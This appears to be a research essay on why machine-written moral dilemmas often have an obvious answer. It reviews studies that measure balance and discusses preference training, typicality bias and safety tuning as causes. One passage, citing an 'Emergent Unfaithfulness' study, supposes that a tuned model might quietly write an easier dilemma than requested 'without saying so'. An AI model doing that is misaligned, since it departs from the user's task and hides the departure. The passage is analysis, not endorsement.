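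The dilemmas are spread almost equally over five levels of agreement among commenters, the lowest being 50% to 60% and the highest at least 90%. A single dilemma's level is only approximate. If 32 commenters split 16 to 16, the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 66%. Commenters may also have read one another's replies before posting, so their votes may not be fully independent.

Russo and colleagues asked ten language models whether the main character's behaviour was acceptable, repeating the question for each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements. They compared each model's share of "acceptable" answers with the share from people. Where people largely agreed, the models came close to the human figure. On the most divisive dilemmas, the average gap was about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 30 for a "council" that pooled all the models' answers. If half of the commenters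 approve, a gap of 34 points means a model approves either 84% or 16% of the time. The models often gave the same verdict repeatedly on stories that had divided people.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. When the researchers told the models which values people tend to raise on each topic, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. Models can apparently imitate a divided public if given data about what that public cares about. Without such data, disagreement between models is a doubtful substitute for human votes.

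The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. People judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. The comprehension test covered only the main facts, so part of the gap may come from subtler details that GPT-4o-mini softened or left out.

The dataset also doesn't quite contain the kind of dilemmas that matter for generated stories, because forum users judge something a person has already done. In one printed example, a supervisor writes up her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a store rule the girl didn't know about. As with the wedding lamb, people could disagree about whether the supervisor was too harsh without seeing two conflicting duties.

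### Why a test still needs clear cases

Most moral questions people meet in a day are easy, such as whether to keep a wallet they found or lie to a customer about faulty brakes. So one might object that a test of only contested dilemmas misrepresents ordinary moral life and makes people and models look more confused about morality than they are.

The mix of cases affects the result. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared people with several language models on both clear and contested cases. When one patient was the better choice in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models nearly always did too. When the considerations conflicted, most of the models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, for example, and less to the time a patient had waited. Testing only clear cases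 would have suggested that the models shared people's values, and testing only contested cases would have hidden how often they agree.

Suppose a model agrees with most people on 98% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones. If nine in ten everyday cases are clear, it agrees with most people on about 94% of them overall. A test made only of contested cases would show 60% agreement.

The objection therefore holds for tests meant to measure how well a model handles everyday morality, which need cases in roughly the proportions people meet in daily life. Even a sample of real posts from an advice forum wouldn't have those proportions, since people are more likely to ask strangers for a verdict when they are in doubt. But the objection doesn't apply to a test of how people or models weigh honesty against loyalty, because clear cases can't measure that.

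Such a test should still include some clear cases, to catch careless voters and models that can't follow the stories. The researcher should report results for the clear cases separately from the rest. The pharmacist's story would work well as a clear case.

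## The ways machine-written dilemmas tip, and how often they do

The pharmacist's story is easy for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to see what each fault does by itself. This version gives her a reason to stay silent as well as a reason to report:

> A hospital pharmacist promises to keep a friend's secret. The friend, who fills prescriptions in the same pharmacy, then admits she has been taking painkillers from the hospital's stock. Reporting her would get her fired, while keeping quiet could lead to a mistake that harms a patient. Should the pharmacist report her?

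No panel has voted on this version either, and most people might still lean toward reporting. But the pharmacist must now either break a promise and get a friend fired, or keep quiet and put patients at risk. Changing one sentence can spoil the dilemma in at least five ways.

### Five ways to tip the story

One option can be plainly wrong. Suppose the story adds, "The friend has been refilling the vials with salt water, and patients are waking from surgery in agony." The promise and the friend's job still matter, but hardly anyone would think they justify silence.

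A mitigating detail makes one option less harmful. If the story adds, "A clinic across town has already offered to hire her", the friend will still be fired, but she will soon be working again. Both duties remain, but breaking the promise does less harm. People may still be divided after one such detail, but probably not after two or three that favor the same side.

A built-in resolution ends the conflict before the reader has to choose. For example, adding "Before the pharmacist can decide, the friend confesses to their manager" would leave the pharmacist with no secret to keep.

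Sometimes both duties can be met. Suppose the story adds, "The friend offers to stay on sick leave until a doctor says she is safe to work." The pharmacist can accept the offer, which protects the patients and keeps her promise. If a survey offers only "report" and "don't report", many people will pick "don't report" because of the sick leave, not out of loyalty.

The stakes can also be too small to matter. Suppose the sentence about the job and the patient becomes, "Reporting her would earn the friend a mild scolding, while keeping quiet would leave the hospital a few tablets short." A panel might split over this, but only because nobody would care much either way.

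A vote can show that a story is lopsided but not which of these faults is responsible, and one story can have several. Finding out how common each fault is therefore takes other kinds of evidence, and researchers have gathered much more of it for some faults than for others.

### A logic check for compatible duties

A computer can check whether two duties are compatible if someone first translates the story into logic. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this for conflicts from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and for a set of synthetic dilemmas, which a model had invented. The translation of each dilemma consists of a premise, P, which states the facts of the story, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. All three are statements that can be true or false. A program called a solver then searches for a way to make them true together. A dilemma passes if it meets three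 conditions:

1. P and D₁ can be true together.
2. P and D₂ can be true together.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

For the balanced pharmacist's story, D₁ could be "the patients are safe" and D₂ "the secret stays secret". The premise would be that the patients are safe only if the pharmacist reports, and that reporting reveals the secret. She can fulfil either duty but not both, so the story passes. If the friend offers to take sick leave, the premise must include another way to keep patients safe, and the story fails the third condition. If the friend has already confessed, the secret is out whatever the pharmacist does, and the story fails the second condition.

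Of the first 130 synthetic dilemmas, 101 (77.7%) passed. In another 20 (15.4%, Wilson interval about 10% to 23%), both duties could be met, so this problem affected a minority of the batch but was not rare. The other nine were malformed. In eight, the premise made one duty impossible to fulfil, and the solver could not read the ninth.

That figure depends on how good the translations were, because the solver works only from them, not from the story. In seven of the 20 dilemmas with compatible duties, the translation contained no facts, so nothing in it could prevent the character from fulfilling both duties, even if something in the story did. Excluding those seven would leave 13, or 10% of the batch.

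A translation can also make an easy story pass. For the dilemmas from novels, the researchers told the translating model to make the two duties mutually exclusive when possible, and suggested writing one duty as a statement and the other as its negation. Any yes-or-no question can pass this way. If D₁ is "the pharmacist reports" and D₂ is "the pharmacist does not report", both the sick-leave version and the original story with the no-punishment programme pass, because she can't both report and not report.

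The example the researchers gave the model has a different fault. In it, a man with no money steals bread for a starving child. One of his two duties is not to steal the bread, but in the premise he has already stolen it, so he cannot fulfil that duty and the example fails the second condition. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report that most of the malformed synthetic dilemmas had this fault. They don't print the prompt that produced those dilemmas, so it is unclear how firmly they asked for incompatible duties.

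The dilemmas from novels did slightly better, with 156 of 185 (84%) passing, compared with 78% of those invented by models. The gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to 16 percentage points, so sampling error could account for all of it. Even a larger gap wouldn't show that novelists invent better conflicts than models do, because a model chose the conflicts from the novels and summarised them.

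The biggest limitation is that the solver treats every duty as absolute. It can establish that a character can't fulfil both duties, but not whether one outweighs the other. The salt-water version of the pharmacist's story can keep the same premise and duties, so it passes even though silence is indefensible. A story with a mitigating detail or trivial stakes would also pass. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest giving the duties weights, which some solvers support. But someone would still have to decide how much a promise weighs against a patient's safety, and the researcher wants to measure people's disagreement about that.

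### What people choose when they have other options

Researchers can also look for compatible duties by offering people a third option and seeing whether they take it. Choi, Yang and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), using 307 dilemmas that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written or refined. For 156 of them, a smaller version of the model picked out conflicts from film synopses and GPT-5 turned them into dilemmas. The other 151 came from an existing collection about risky choices that AI systems might face, and GPT-5 expanded their brief options.

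Each dilemma had two extra options. One was a compromise that kept at least one important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem by introducing a new principle, someone the story had left out, or a different timescale or institution. In the pharmacist's case, sick leave would be a compromise, and pressing the hospital to offer treatment to every employee with an addiction might be a reframing. People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote the rest.

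Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took a majority vote. One of the extra options won in about 60% of the dilemmas when people had written those options and 62% when GPT-5 had. Compromises did better than reframed options in both groups.

Two of the four options were extra ones, so people choosing at random would have picked an extra option half the time. The observed rate of roughly three in five is clearly above that, though not by a wide margin, so it doesn't by itself show that three in five machine-written dilemmas have a way out. On nearly 40% of the dilemmas, the panel preferred one of the original options even with two alternatives.

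People may also choose a compromise when the conflict is real. The researchers asked for extra options that would ease the conflict without fully resolving it, so a compromise might partly breach both duties. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once in a dilemma about war. Many people apparently prefer partly fulfilling two duties to abandoning one. A stricter test would ask voters whether the extra option left anyone with a legitimate complaint. Nobody would have much to complain about if the friend could take paid sick leave and the patients were safe, but letting her work unsupervised for a month while she tries to quit would leave the patients at some risk.

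The subject of a story also made a difference. In the dilemmas based on films, people rarely chose either extra option when the conflict was about safety and security. Choi and colleagues think people want a more decisive answer when someone's safety is at stake. Another possibility is that such stories leave less room for a middle course, since a rescuer usually either saves someone or doesn't.

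Language models would be a poor replacement for the human voters here. On average, the 15 models in the study chose an extra option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but human choices barely differed between the two sets. If a researcher asked a model whether a dilemma had an acceptable third option, the answer might depend heavily on who had written that option.

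### Stakes that are too small or uneven

The best data on stakes comes from an older study, published in 2024 by Fränken and colleagues, who wanted the harm and the benefit in each of their template-based stories to be about equally large. They asked GPT-4 to pair mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with very large benefits. To check whether GPT-4 had matched them, they had 80 people rate the harms and benefits in ten scenarios separately, from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). For example, a rater would read that Noor could renovate a park, and then judge either the park's closure or the improved facilities.

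GPT-4's severe versions worsened the harms more than they improved the benefits. Ratings of harms fell by 1.42 points between the mild and severe versions, while ratings of benefits rose by only 0.69. A researcher who tries to make a dilemma more gripping this way can therefore also make it more lopsided. If a mild harm and a mild benefit were each one point from the middle of the scale, the severe harm would be about 2.4 points from the middle and the large benefit only 1.7.

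These ratings are only a rough guide to moral weight. One point of badness may not cancel one point of goodness, and a benefit that already scores 6 has little room to rise. Raters also never had to choose between the harm and the benefit. Still, the result shows that asking a model to raise the stakes on both sides doesn't guarantee they will rise equally.

For their second experiment, Fränken and colleagues kept only the items with mild harms and benefits. They wanted to study subtle features of a story, such as whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and earlier research had found that a severe harm can overshadow these. Mild items avoid that problem but may leave the reader with little to decide. In the park story, Noor "faces a moral dilemma", but few people would be troubled by either choice. If she renovates, the residents temporarily lose a place they love and feel disappointed,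 and if she doesn't, some of the facilities stay as they are. The word "temporarily" is itself a mitigating detail.

In another version of the park story, the researchers deliberately built in a resolution. The city has ordered construction that will close the space whatever Noor does, so refusing to renovate would spare nobody. Across all the scenarios in the experiment, people rated actions only 0.24 points more permissible on average when the harm was bound to happen anyway. Whether the harm was a means or a side effect changed the ratings by just 0.09 points. Mild stakes may be one reason these effects were so small, and Fränken and colleagues saw a need for scenarios that would produce stronger effects.

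More recent teams also seem to have found their material too tame, since they tried to raise the stakes. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes a prompt for rewriting existing scenarios so that the choice becomes "very difficult to decide", by adding conflicting loyalties, legal and professional risks, possible harm to other people, time pressure and incomplete information. Choi and colleagues turned to film plots because they considered the everyday conflicts in earlier collections relatively simple. These choices don't show how many of the earlier stories were weak.

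Some items on the MoReBench list would add more tension than moral conflict. A pharmacist with ten minutes to decide will feel worse than one with a week, but she has the same duties. Incomplete information makes a choice harder factually rather than morally, as when a doctor doesn't know which poison a patient swallowed. Conflicting loyalties are more promising because they can add a second duty.

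### Votes on whole stories

Ratings and logic checks cover only parts of a dilemma, but a lopsided vote would show that the story as a whole favors one side, whatever the cause. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues collected votes on the easy half of their survey but not on the hard half, where an even split would have mattered.

GPT-4 wrote the easy half of the scenarios. The researchers gave it one moral rule at a time and asked for 25 scenarios in which one action followed the rule, the other broke it, and the right choice was obvious. GPT-4 complied, but the choices were sometimes absurd. In one scenario, a surgeon performing a risky operation can either follow the proper procedures or "make a critical mistake", even though surgeons don't choose to make mistakes.

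The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios from the 1,142 that GPT-4 produced. Three annotators then read each remaining scenario and said whether the first action was clearly preferable. All three gave the same answer 90% of the time. The researchers dropped the scenarios that most annotators considered ambiguous, leaving 687. Models can evidently write one-sided scenarios that people recognise as one-sided, at least when asked to.

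For the ambiguous half, the researchers first tried having a model write cases without examples, but the results were limited in quality and variety. So they showed text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, five of their own handwritten scenarios at a time. They also told it to add something to each story that made breaking the rule more attractive, which is roughly the opposite of letting the rule-abiding option win easily.

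Annotators were asked which rules each action broke, but not which action they preferred. The researchers judged for themselves whether each scenario was ambiguous enough. They also cut scenarios for other faults, such as jargon, so the drop from 2,000 to 680 doesn't measure how many were lopsided.

Some of the scenarios classed as ambiguous still look lopsided. Scherrer and colleagues print three machine-written scenarios that they picked at random from the ambiguous half. In one, a student can write a final paper or pay a friend to write it, which is a temptation to cheat rather than a moral conflict. In another, an employee can expose an employer's illegal use of banned pesticides or stay silent, and the story includes no moral reason for silence. In the third, which is harder, armed thugs surround a house and threaten to burn it down unless the owner hands over some valuables, and the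 owner has a gun and could shoot them all.

The handwritten examples beside them tend to give each side more support. In one, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to lose all their money, and the reader can freeze the friend's account. This would protect the friend from ruin but take away their control over their own money.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. If two of three randomly chosen scenarios are lopsided, the Wilson interval for the lopsided share of the whole collection runs from 21% to 94%. Calling those two lopsided is also a reader's judgement, which a vote would replace. Later research hasn't filled this gap. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) used items from the ambiguous half to build 60 scenarios for a study of people's moral judgements. But its scenarios describe someone who has already acted, and their circumstances were deliberately varied to produce a range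 of verdicts, so people's answers can't show how they would have divided on the originals.

Better evidence comes from *Moral Safety in LLMs*, in which Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) studied whether models treat people less fairly when a story only hints at their race or gender. They needed ordinary dilemmas, so they adapted 100 of GPT-4's stories from DailyDilemmas. GPT-4 also did the rewriting, and people checked its work. Three annotators then chose an option for each dilemma, once from the story alone and once after reading the consequences of both choices.

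Any two annotators chose the same option only about 65% to 69% of the time. Doubling the rate of disagreement gives an average balance score of roughly 0.62 to 0.70, similar to that of a collection in which every story divided people about 80/20. The agreement rates also imply that all three annotators chose the same option on only about half the stories. If every story divided people 90/10, they would be expected to do so on 73%.

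An average can hide a mixture of contested and easy stories, but it limits how many can be easy. If some stories divided people 90/10 and the rest divided them evenly, about six in ten would have to be 90/10 to match even the highest level of agreement between the annotators. If the rest were less evenly balanced, the share of 90/10 stories would have to be smaller. So at least four in ten of these dilemmas were probably more contested than 90/10, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machine-written dilemmas nearly always have an obvious answer.

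These annotators seem to have read the stories closely, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement about what to do. They also had to say which option was better for the person described, regardless of whether it was right. Their agreement on that question was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

This result may not apply to all machine-written dilemmas. There were only three annotators, so one person with unusual views would affect two of the three pairs. Shafiei and colleagues discarded stories they couldn't adapt to have four anonymous people in the roles, so the sample wasn't random, although they weren't selecting for difficulty. Chiu and colleagues had also started from everyday actions on which they expected people to disagree. A model given only a request for a dilemma might do worse.

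Some researchers have replaced human voters with models. For *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas and three other models estimated how likely they were to choose each option. The researchers kept a dilemma only if those estimates differed enough. This filter selects for disagreement between models, so it can remove dilemmas on which all three confidently agree, but it also removes some that seem well balanced. If every model gives each option a 50% chance, their estimates are identical and the dilemma is rejected. A dilemma is likely to pass if one model is 95% sure of the first option and another is 95% sure of the second.

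### Which faults researchers have counted

Only one of the five faults has anything like a direct count. The logic check found that both duties could be met in 15% of one batch of synthetic dilemmas, although poor translations may have raised or lowered that figure. Some of the eight dilemmas in which one duty was impossible may have contained built-in resolutions, but translation errors could equally explain the result. Without a comparison against the stories, the built-in resolution is known only from examples such as the friend who has already asked for treatment.

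The evidence for dilemmas with a plainly wrong option also comes mainly from examples, such as the student tempted to buy a paper. The annotators' votes on the 100 adapted dilemmas give an upper limit on how common very lopsided stories are in that set, but a lopsided vote could come from a wrong option, a mitigating detail or several faults together. The evidence for small stakes consists of ratings of ten scenarios and the impressions of researchers who wanted stronger material.

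Mitigating details are the least studied of the five, even though they are central to the complaint about safety-tuned models. To count them, researchers would have to remove each suspicious detail and see whether the vote became more even. They could start with the hospital's no-punishment programme.

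## Why a tuned model might favour one side

A model gives the pharmacist's hospital a no-punishment programme because that kind of detail is likely to come next in the story. People who blame safety training claim that the training made it more likely. A short calculation shows that preference training can change a model's stories that much, but it is much less clear that the change favours one side of a dilemma.

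### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

For a single prompt, the usual form of preference training, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here y is a possible draft, R(y) is its reward, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and π(y) is the probability that the tuned model does. The sum on the left is the average reward. The sum on the right measures how far the probabilities have moved, and developers choose β, which sets the penalty for moving them.

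*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. At the best set of probabilities, no small adjustment can improve the total. That holds only if log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + R(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every draft. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The tuned model keeps the starting probability of each draft and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

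A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 60% of a base model's dilemmas are lopsided, and raters give every lopsided draft one more unit of reward than every balanced one. Under the standard model of how people compare two answers, raters would then prefer the lopsided draft about 73% of the time. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a lopsided draft by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so about 92% of the tuned model's dilemmas are lopsided.

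The share would be 80% with a stiffer penalty (β = 1) and 99% with a weaker one (β = 0.25). Even if raters picked the lopsided draft only 55% of the time, a β of 0.1 would bring the share to 92%.

By the same formula, if raters preferred balanced dilemmas by one unit and β were 0.5, tuning would cut the lopsided share from 60% to 17%. Whether tuning raises or lowers that share therefore depends on what raters reward, and either preference is plausible. One rater might find the story in which no patient was affected more pleasant to read, while another might think that a request for a dilemma deserves a hard one.

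The calculation also describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. Developers usually start preference training from an instruction-tuned model, so π₀ already includes any effect instruction tuning had on the stories.

### Raters reward what is familiar

Raters may narrow a model's stories even if they have no opinion about lopsided dilemmas. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use a base model's probabilities as a measure of familiarity, because a base model learns which text is common. The reward then has two parts:

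R(y) = r(y) + α log π₀(y),

where r(y) is how good the draft really is and α is how much raters favour the familiar. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β).

If several drafts are equally good, only the exponent changes how often the model writes each one. Suppose a base model can write only three dilemmas, all equally good. Half the time it writes about an employee who discovers fraud, 30% of the time about a friend's secret, and 20% of the time about an interpreter who could soften an insult at a peace talk. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and the fraud story takes 92%. The interpreter story almost disappears, even though raters didn't consider it worse than the others.

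An exponent of 2 resembles a sampling temperature of 0.5, except that the exponent applies to whole stories instead of single tokens and is built into the model.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. When a response went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its predicted chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

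However, equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear answer is more helpful than a muddled one and probably also more typical, so some of the apparent preference for familiar responses may be a preference for clarity.

The estimate is also easy to misread because the formula uses the log probability of a whole response, while the estimates use the average per token. For a 100-token story, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent would therefore be about 1.06, not 6.7. Even this small increase above 1 matters, because whole stories differ enormously in probability. If one 100-token story had an average log probability per token 0.2 higher than another's, typicality bias alone would triple its odds relative to the other.

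Typicality bias favours common plots, whether or not their dilemmas are easy to resolve. It would make dilemmas more lopsided only if the ones base models write most often are already lopsided. If the most common dilemma were as balanced as the attorney's, typicality bias would make balanced dilemmas more common.

### Less variety after tuning

Tuned models usually give less varied responses. *Verbalized Sampling* measured this in Tulu 3, a family of open models with public versions from each stage of training, by comparing the meanings of repeated responses to one prompt. On this measure, 0% means that the responses all have the same meaning. Diversity was 22.5% in the base model and 5.3% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on raters' comparisons of responses. It stayed around 15% when the researchers asked for several responses at once with a probability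 for each.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that common tuning methods make models more predictable. In the experiments, tuned models tended to write poetry that most people would enjoy but that was perhaps less striking. They might likewise write dilemmas that nobody objects to.

But some of the loss comes from instruction tuning rather than from raters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through each stage of training on 15 tasks. Instruction tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. The paper links the heavier loss to training examples that came from only two teacher models, so the answers the model learned to imitate were much alike. DPO then removed more diversity from the Instruct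 models than from the Think models, which had little left. On three maths and coding tasks, DPO made the Think models slightly more varied.

Loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that further training on examples can correct both too much variety and too little. Which problem occurs depends on the model and the dataset.

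None of this research measured whether tuning made dilemmas easier to decide. Variety and balance are different. A model could write the attorney's story every time and still divide its readers, or write a hundred different stories that each have an obvious answer. The lost variety shows that tuning can make a few kinds of story dominate, but not that those kinds are the lopsided ones.

The HelpSteer result also gives no particular reason to suspect safety training. Raters were judging how helpful each response was, and a preference for familiar answers has no obvious connection to preventing harm.

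### Advice in place of a story

Raters probably see few requests for moral dilemmas. So if tuning makes dilemmas lopsided, the model is most likely carrying over a habit from other kinds of request.

One such habit is giving advice. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague who steals painkillers will probably hear that many hospitals have confidential treatment schemes, and that the colleague should be encouraged to ask for help. Both suggestions appear as facts in the pharmacist's story, where the hospital has a no-punishment programme and the friend has already asked for treatment. A model could produce this story if it treated "write a dilemma about a pharmacist" a little like "I am a pharmacist with a dilemma" and wrote its advice into the plot.

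The evidence for this explanation is indirect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models carry out a task as asked when doing so conflicts with their alignment training. In matched pairs, every tuned model was less faithful to the task when there was a conflict, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gaps were smallest, at 6 points or less, in two instruction-tuned models with no explicit safety tuning, and consistently larger in preference-trained models. If a request for a hard dilemma conflicts with a tuned model's habit of being reassuring, the model might write an easier one without saying so. But the study did not measure how evenly a story divides its readers.

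Rewards can also make a model more likely to give verdicts on moral questions, even when nobody intends to reward them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a small instruction-tuned model judge its own arguments about dilemmas from novels and rewarded it for the better ones. Its judgements broadly agreed with those of human annotators. On its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used words such as "must" and "should" about one standard deviation more often than on its first, and words such as "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style that the researchers tracked. On a separate set of everyday advice posts, the share of indirect, hedged answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

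After training, the model acknowledged ambiguity slightly more often on the ambiguous half of Scherrer and colleagues' survey, 19.1% of the time compared with 16.0% before. But it had become more decisive about cases that it still described as hard. These results come from a model answering dilemmas, and nobody tested whether the dilemmas it wrote also changed.

### Stories without serious harm or bad people

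Developers also train models to avoid harmful content, and a dilemma often needs the threat of harm. In the balanced version of the pharmacist's story, silence could lead to a mistake that hurts a patient. If a model leaves that risk out of the story, the duty to report becomes much weaker.

Avoiding harm makes a story lopsided only if the model softens one side more than the other. If it removed the danger to patients and also let the friend keep her job, the pharmacist would have little to decide. But a model could easily soften the sides unevenly when the harms are of different kinds. Safety training probably makes a model avoid a patient's death more than a friend's dismissal, so it might cut the death and keep the dismissal, leaving the pharmacist little reason to speak up.

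GPT-4 described severe harms when Fränken and colleagues asked for them, which is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Any reluctance to describe such harms must therefore mainly affect what a model writes when a prompt leaves the stakes open.

There is more evidence about bad people than about bad outcomes. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a description of the character and the scene, and an instruction to act as an expert actor. Other language models then marked every line or action that was out of character and deducted more points for more serious lapses.

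The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came when characters became selfish, before they became cruel. Asking models to reason before they answered didn't help. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, but a Claude model had them shout insults and shove each other.

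This could matter because many dilemmas depend on someone selfish or dishonest. The friend in the pharmacist's story steals drugs but has already asked for help, which makes her flawed but good. An egoist would have denied the theft and let a junior colleague take the blame. The pharmacist would then have to weigh her promise against harm to an innocent person, and keeping the secret would be much harder to defend. A writer who can't create a believable liar has fewer conflicts to work with, though including one won't always make a dilemma more balanced.

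Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the drop, but they tested no base models, so they can't rule out that the drop was there before safety training. Their other evidence is mixed. They note that Claude models, which they consider strongly safety-tuned, ranked only 10th to 16th out of 18 at playing villains, despite ranking near the top for general conversation. But the two worst models were Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which they don't single out as especially safety-tuned.

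They also report that models lost more points on characters with negative traits such as cruelty (3.41 on average) than on those with positive traits (3.16). But the average penalty was 3.43 for loyal paragons and 3.33 for cruel villains. Avoiding bad behaviour wouldn't explain such a large penalty for loyalty. Some of these characters may be hard to play, or hard for another language model to judge.

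### Stories in which things turn out well

A model might also write a lopsided dilemma because it tends to write cheerful stories in general. The best measurements are of an older model, GPT-4. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 synopses of recent films from Wikipedia. They gave GPT-4 the title, genre and opening situation of each, with the names changed, and had it write its own synopsis. For 440 of the human and machine synopses, three trained annotators identified the overall shape of the story and the sentences where its main turning points occurred.

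GPT-4's stories almost never ended badly. The main character's fortunes gradually declined in 14.6% of the human film synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's stories. A fall, a recovery and a final fall occurred in 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's stories. GPT-4 more often wrote a steady rise from misery to success, which made up 13.0% of its stories and 4.4% of the human synopses.

The major setback and the climax also came earlier in GPT-4's stories than in the films, and Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to introduce them briefly and resolve them quickly. To estimate tension, they had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, then looked up the intensity of each adjective in a published word list. The human stories were more intense throughout, and the gap widened in the second half.

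A moral dilemma should stop at the point of greatest tension. A model that habitually continues past that point would add the next event, such as the friend's confession to her manager, which resolves the conflict before the reader has to choose. A milder version of this habit would explain why models add mitigating details. For example, the friend loses her job, but a clinic across town has already offered to hire her.

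Tian and colleagues mention training on human feedback as one possible explanation for GPT-4's happy endings. Their study can't test this, because it compares GPT-4 with people, not with an untuned version of the model. Film-makers are also an unusual comparison, since they are paid to keep an audience in suspense. The average person might write a synopsis as tame as GPT-4's.

The habit can be changed. When the researchers had models plan a story's turning points explicitly, suspense improved by about 40%, so GPT-4 could write tenser stories than it did by default.

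### Causes that don't involve tuning

A base model might write lopsided dilemmas because people do. Its pretraining text includes fables, sermons, workplace ethics quizzes and advice columns, and many of these present a hard choice in order to recommend one answer. The moral of a fable, for example, depends on one choice being better. The film synopses show how a model could exaggerate a human habit. A fall followed by a recovery was the most common story shape in the human synopses, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. Typicality bias would strengthen an existing human preference in this way.

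Short formats could also make dilemmas lopsided. Chiu and colleagues asked for only three sentences. That is enough to say that a pharmacist's friend steals painkillers, but hardly enough to also explain the promise, the likely dismissal and the danger to patients. Leaving out any of these weakens one side. A longer story has room for all three, though a writer could also use the space to add an easy way out, such as a no-punishment programme.

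A prompt can also tilt a story towards one side, for instance by naming one value as the good one. Prompts can change a model's behaviour as much as training does. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four chosen examples in the prompt of a model they had not trained, and this matched or exceeded most of the effects of their training. Indirect answers to advice posts fell to 0.1%, and the model became much less likely to change its verdict when the researchers reversed the order of the options. A fault attributed to a model may therefore come from the examples in its prompt.

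Finally, a model may lack the skill to build a balanced conflict. Tian and colleagues suspected that models write flat stories partly because they don't understand how stories work. They asked people and models to find the five main turning points in a synopsis. People identified them correctly 46.6% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 25.3% of the time. For the major setback, the figures were 45.4% and 23.3%. A model that can't tell where a story is most difficult will struggle to end a dilemma there. Models have improved greatly since that test, so if skill were the main problem, the best current models should write much more balanced dilemmas than GPT-4 did.

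These causes can combine with tuning. In the invented case, 60% of the base model's dilemmas were lopsided before any rater saw them, and the raters' mild preference accounted for the rest of the lopsidedness.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The explanations make different predictions about when lopsided dilemmas become common and what should accompany them:

| Suggested cause | When lopsided dilemmas become common | What else should happen |
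|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer easy dilemmas | After preference training | A weaker penalty (lower β) makes the problem worse |
| Typicality bias | After preference training, if the commonest base plots are lopsided | A few plots take over |
| Habit of giving advice | After instruction tuning or preference training | Added facts resemble recommendations, such as a support scheme |
| Avoidance of grave harm | After training on safety data | Stories about death or abuse tip more than stories about white lies |
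| Habit of cheerful stories | After instruction tuning or preference training | The model's other fiction also becomes happier |
| Moral tales in pretraining text | Already in the base model | Tuning changes little unless raters share the taste |
| Short formats | In every version | Longer stories divide people more evenly |
| One-sided prompts | In every version | Rewording the prompt removes most of the problem |
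| Limited skill | In every version | Stronger models do better |

To find out at which stage of training the problem appears, a researcher could give the same requests to several versions of one model, including the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions. People would then vote on the resulting dilemmas without knowing which version wrote each one.

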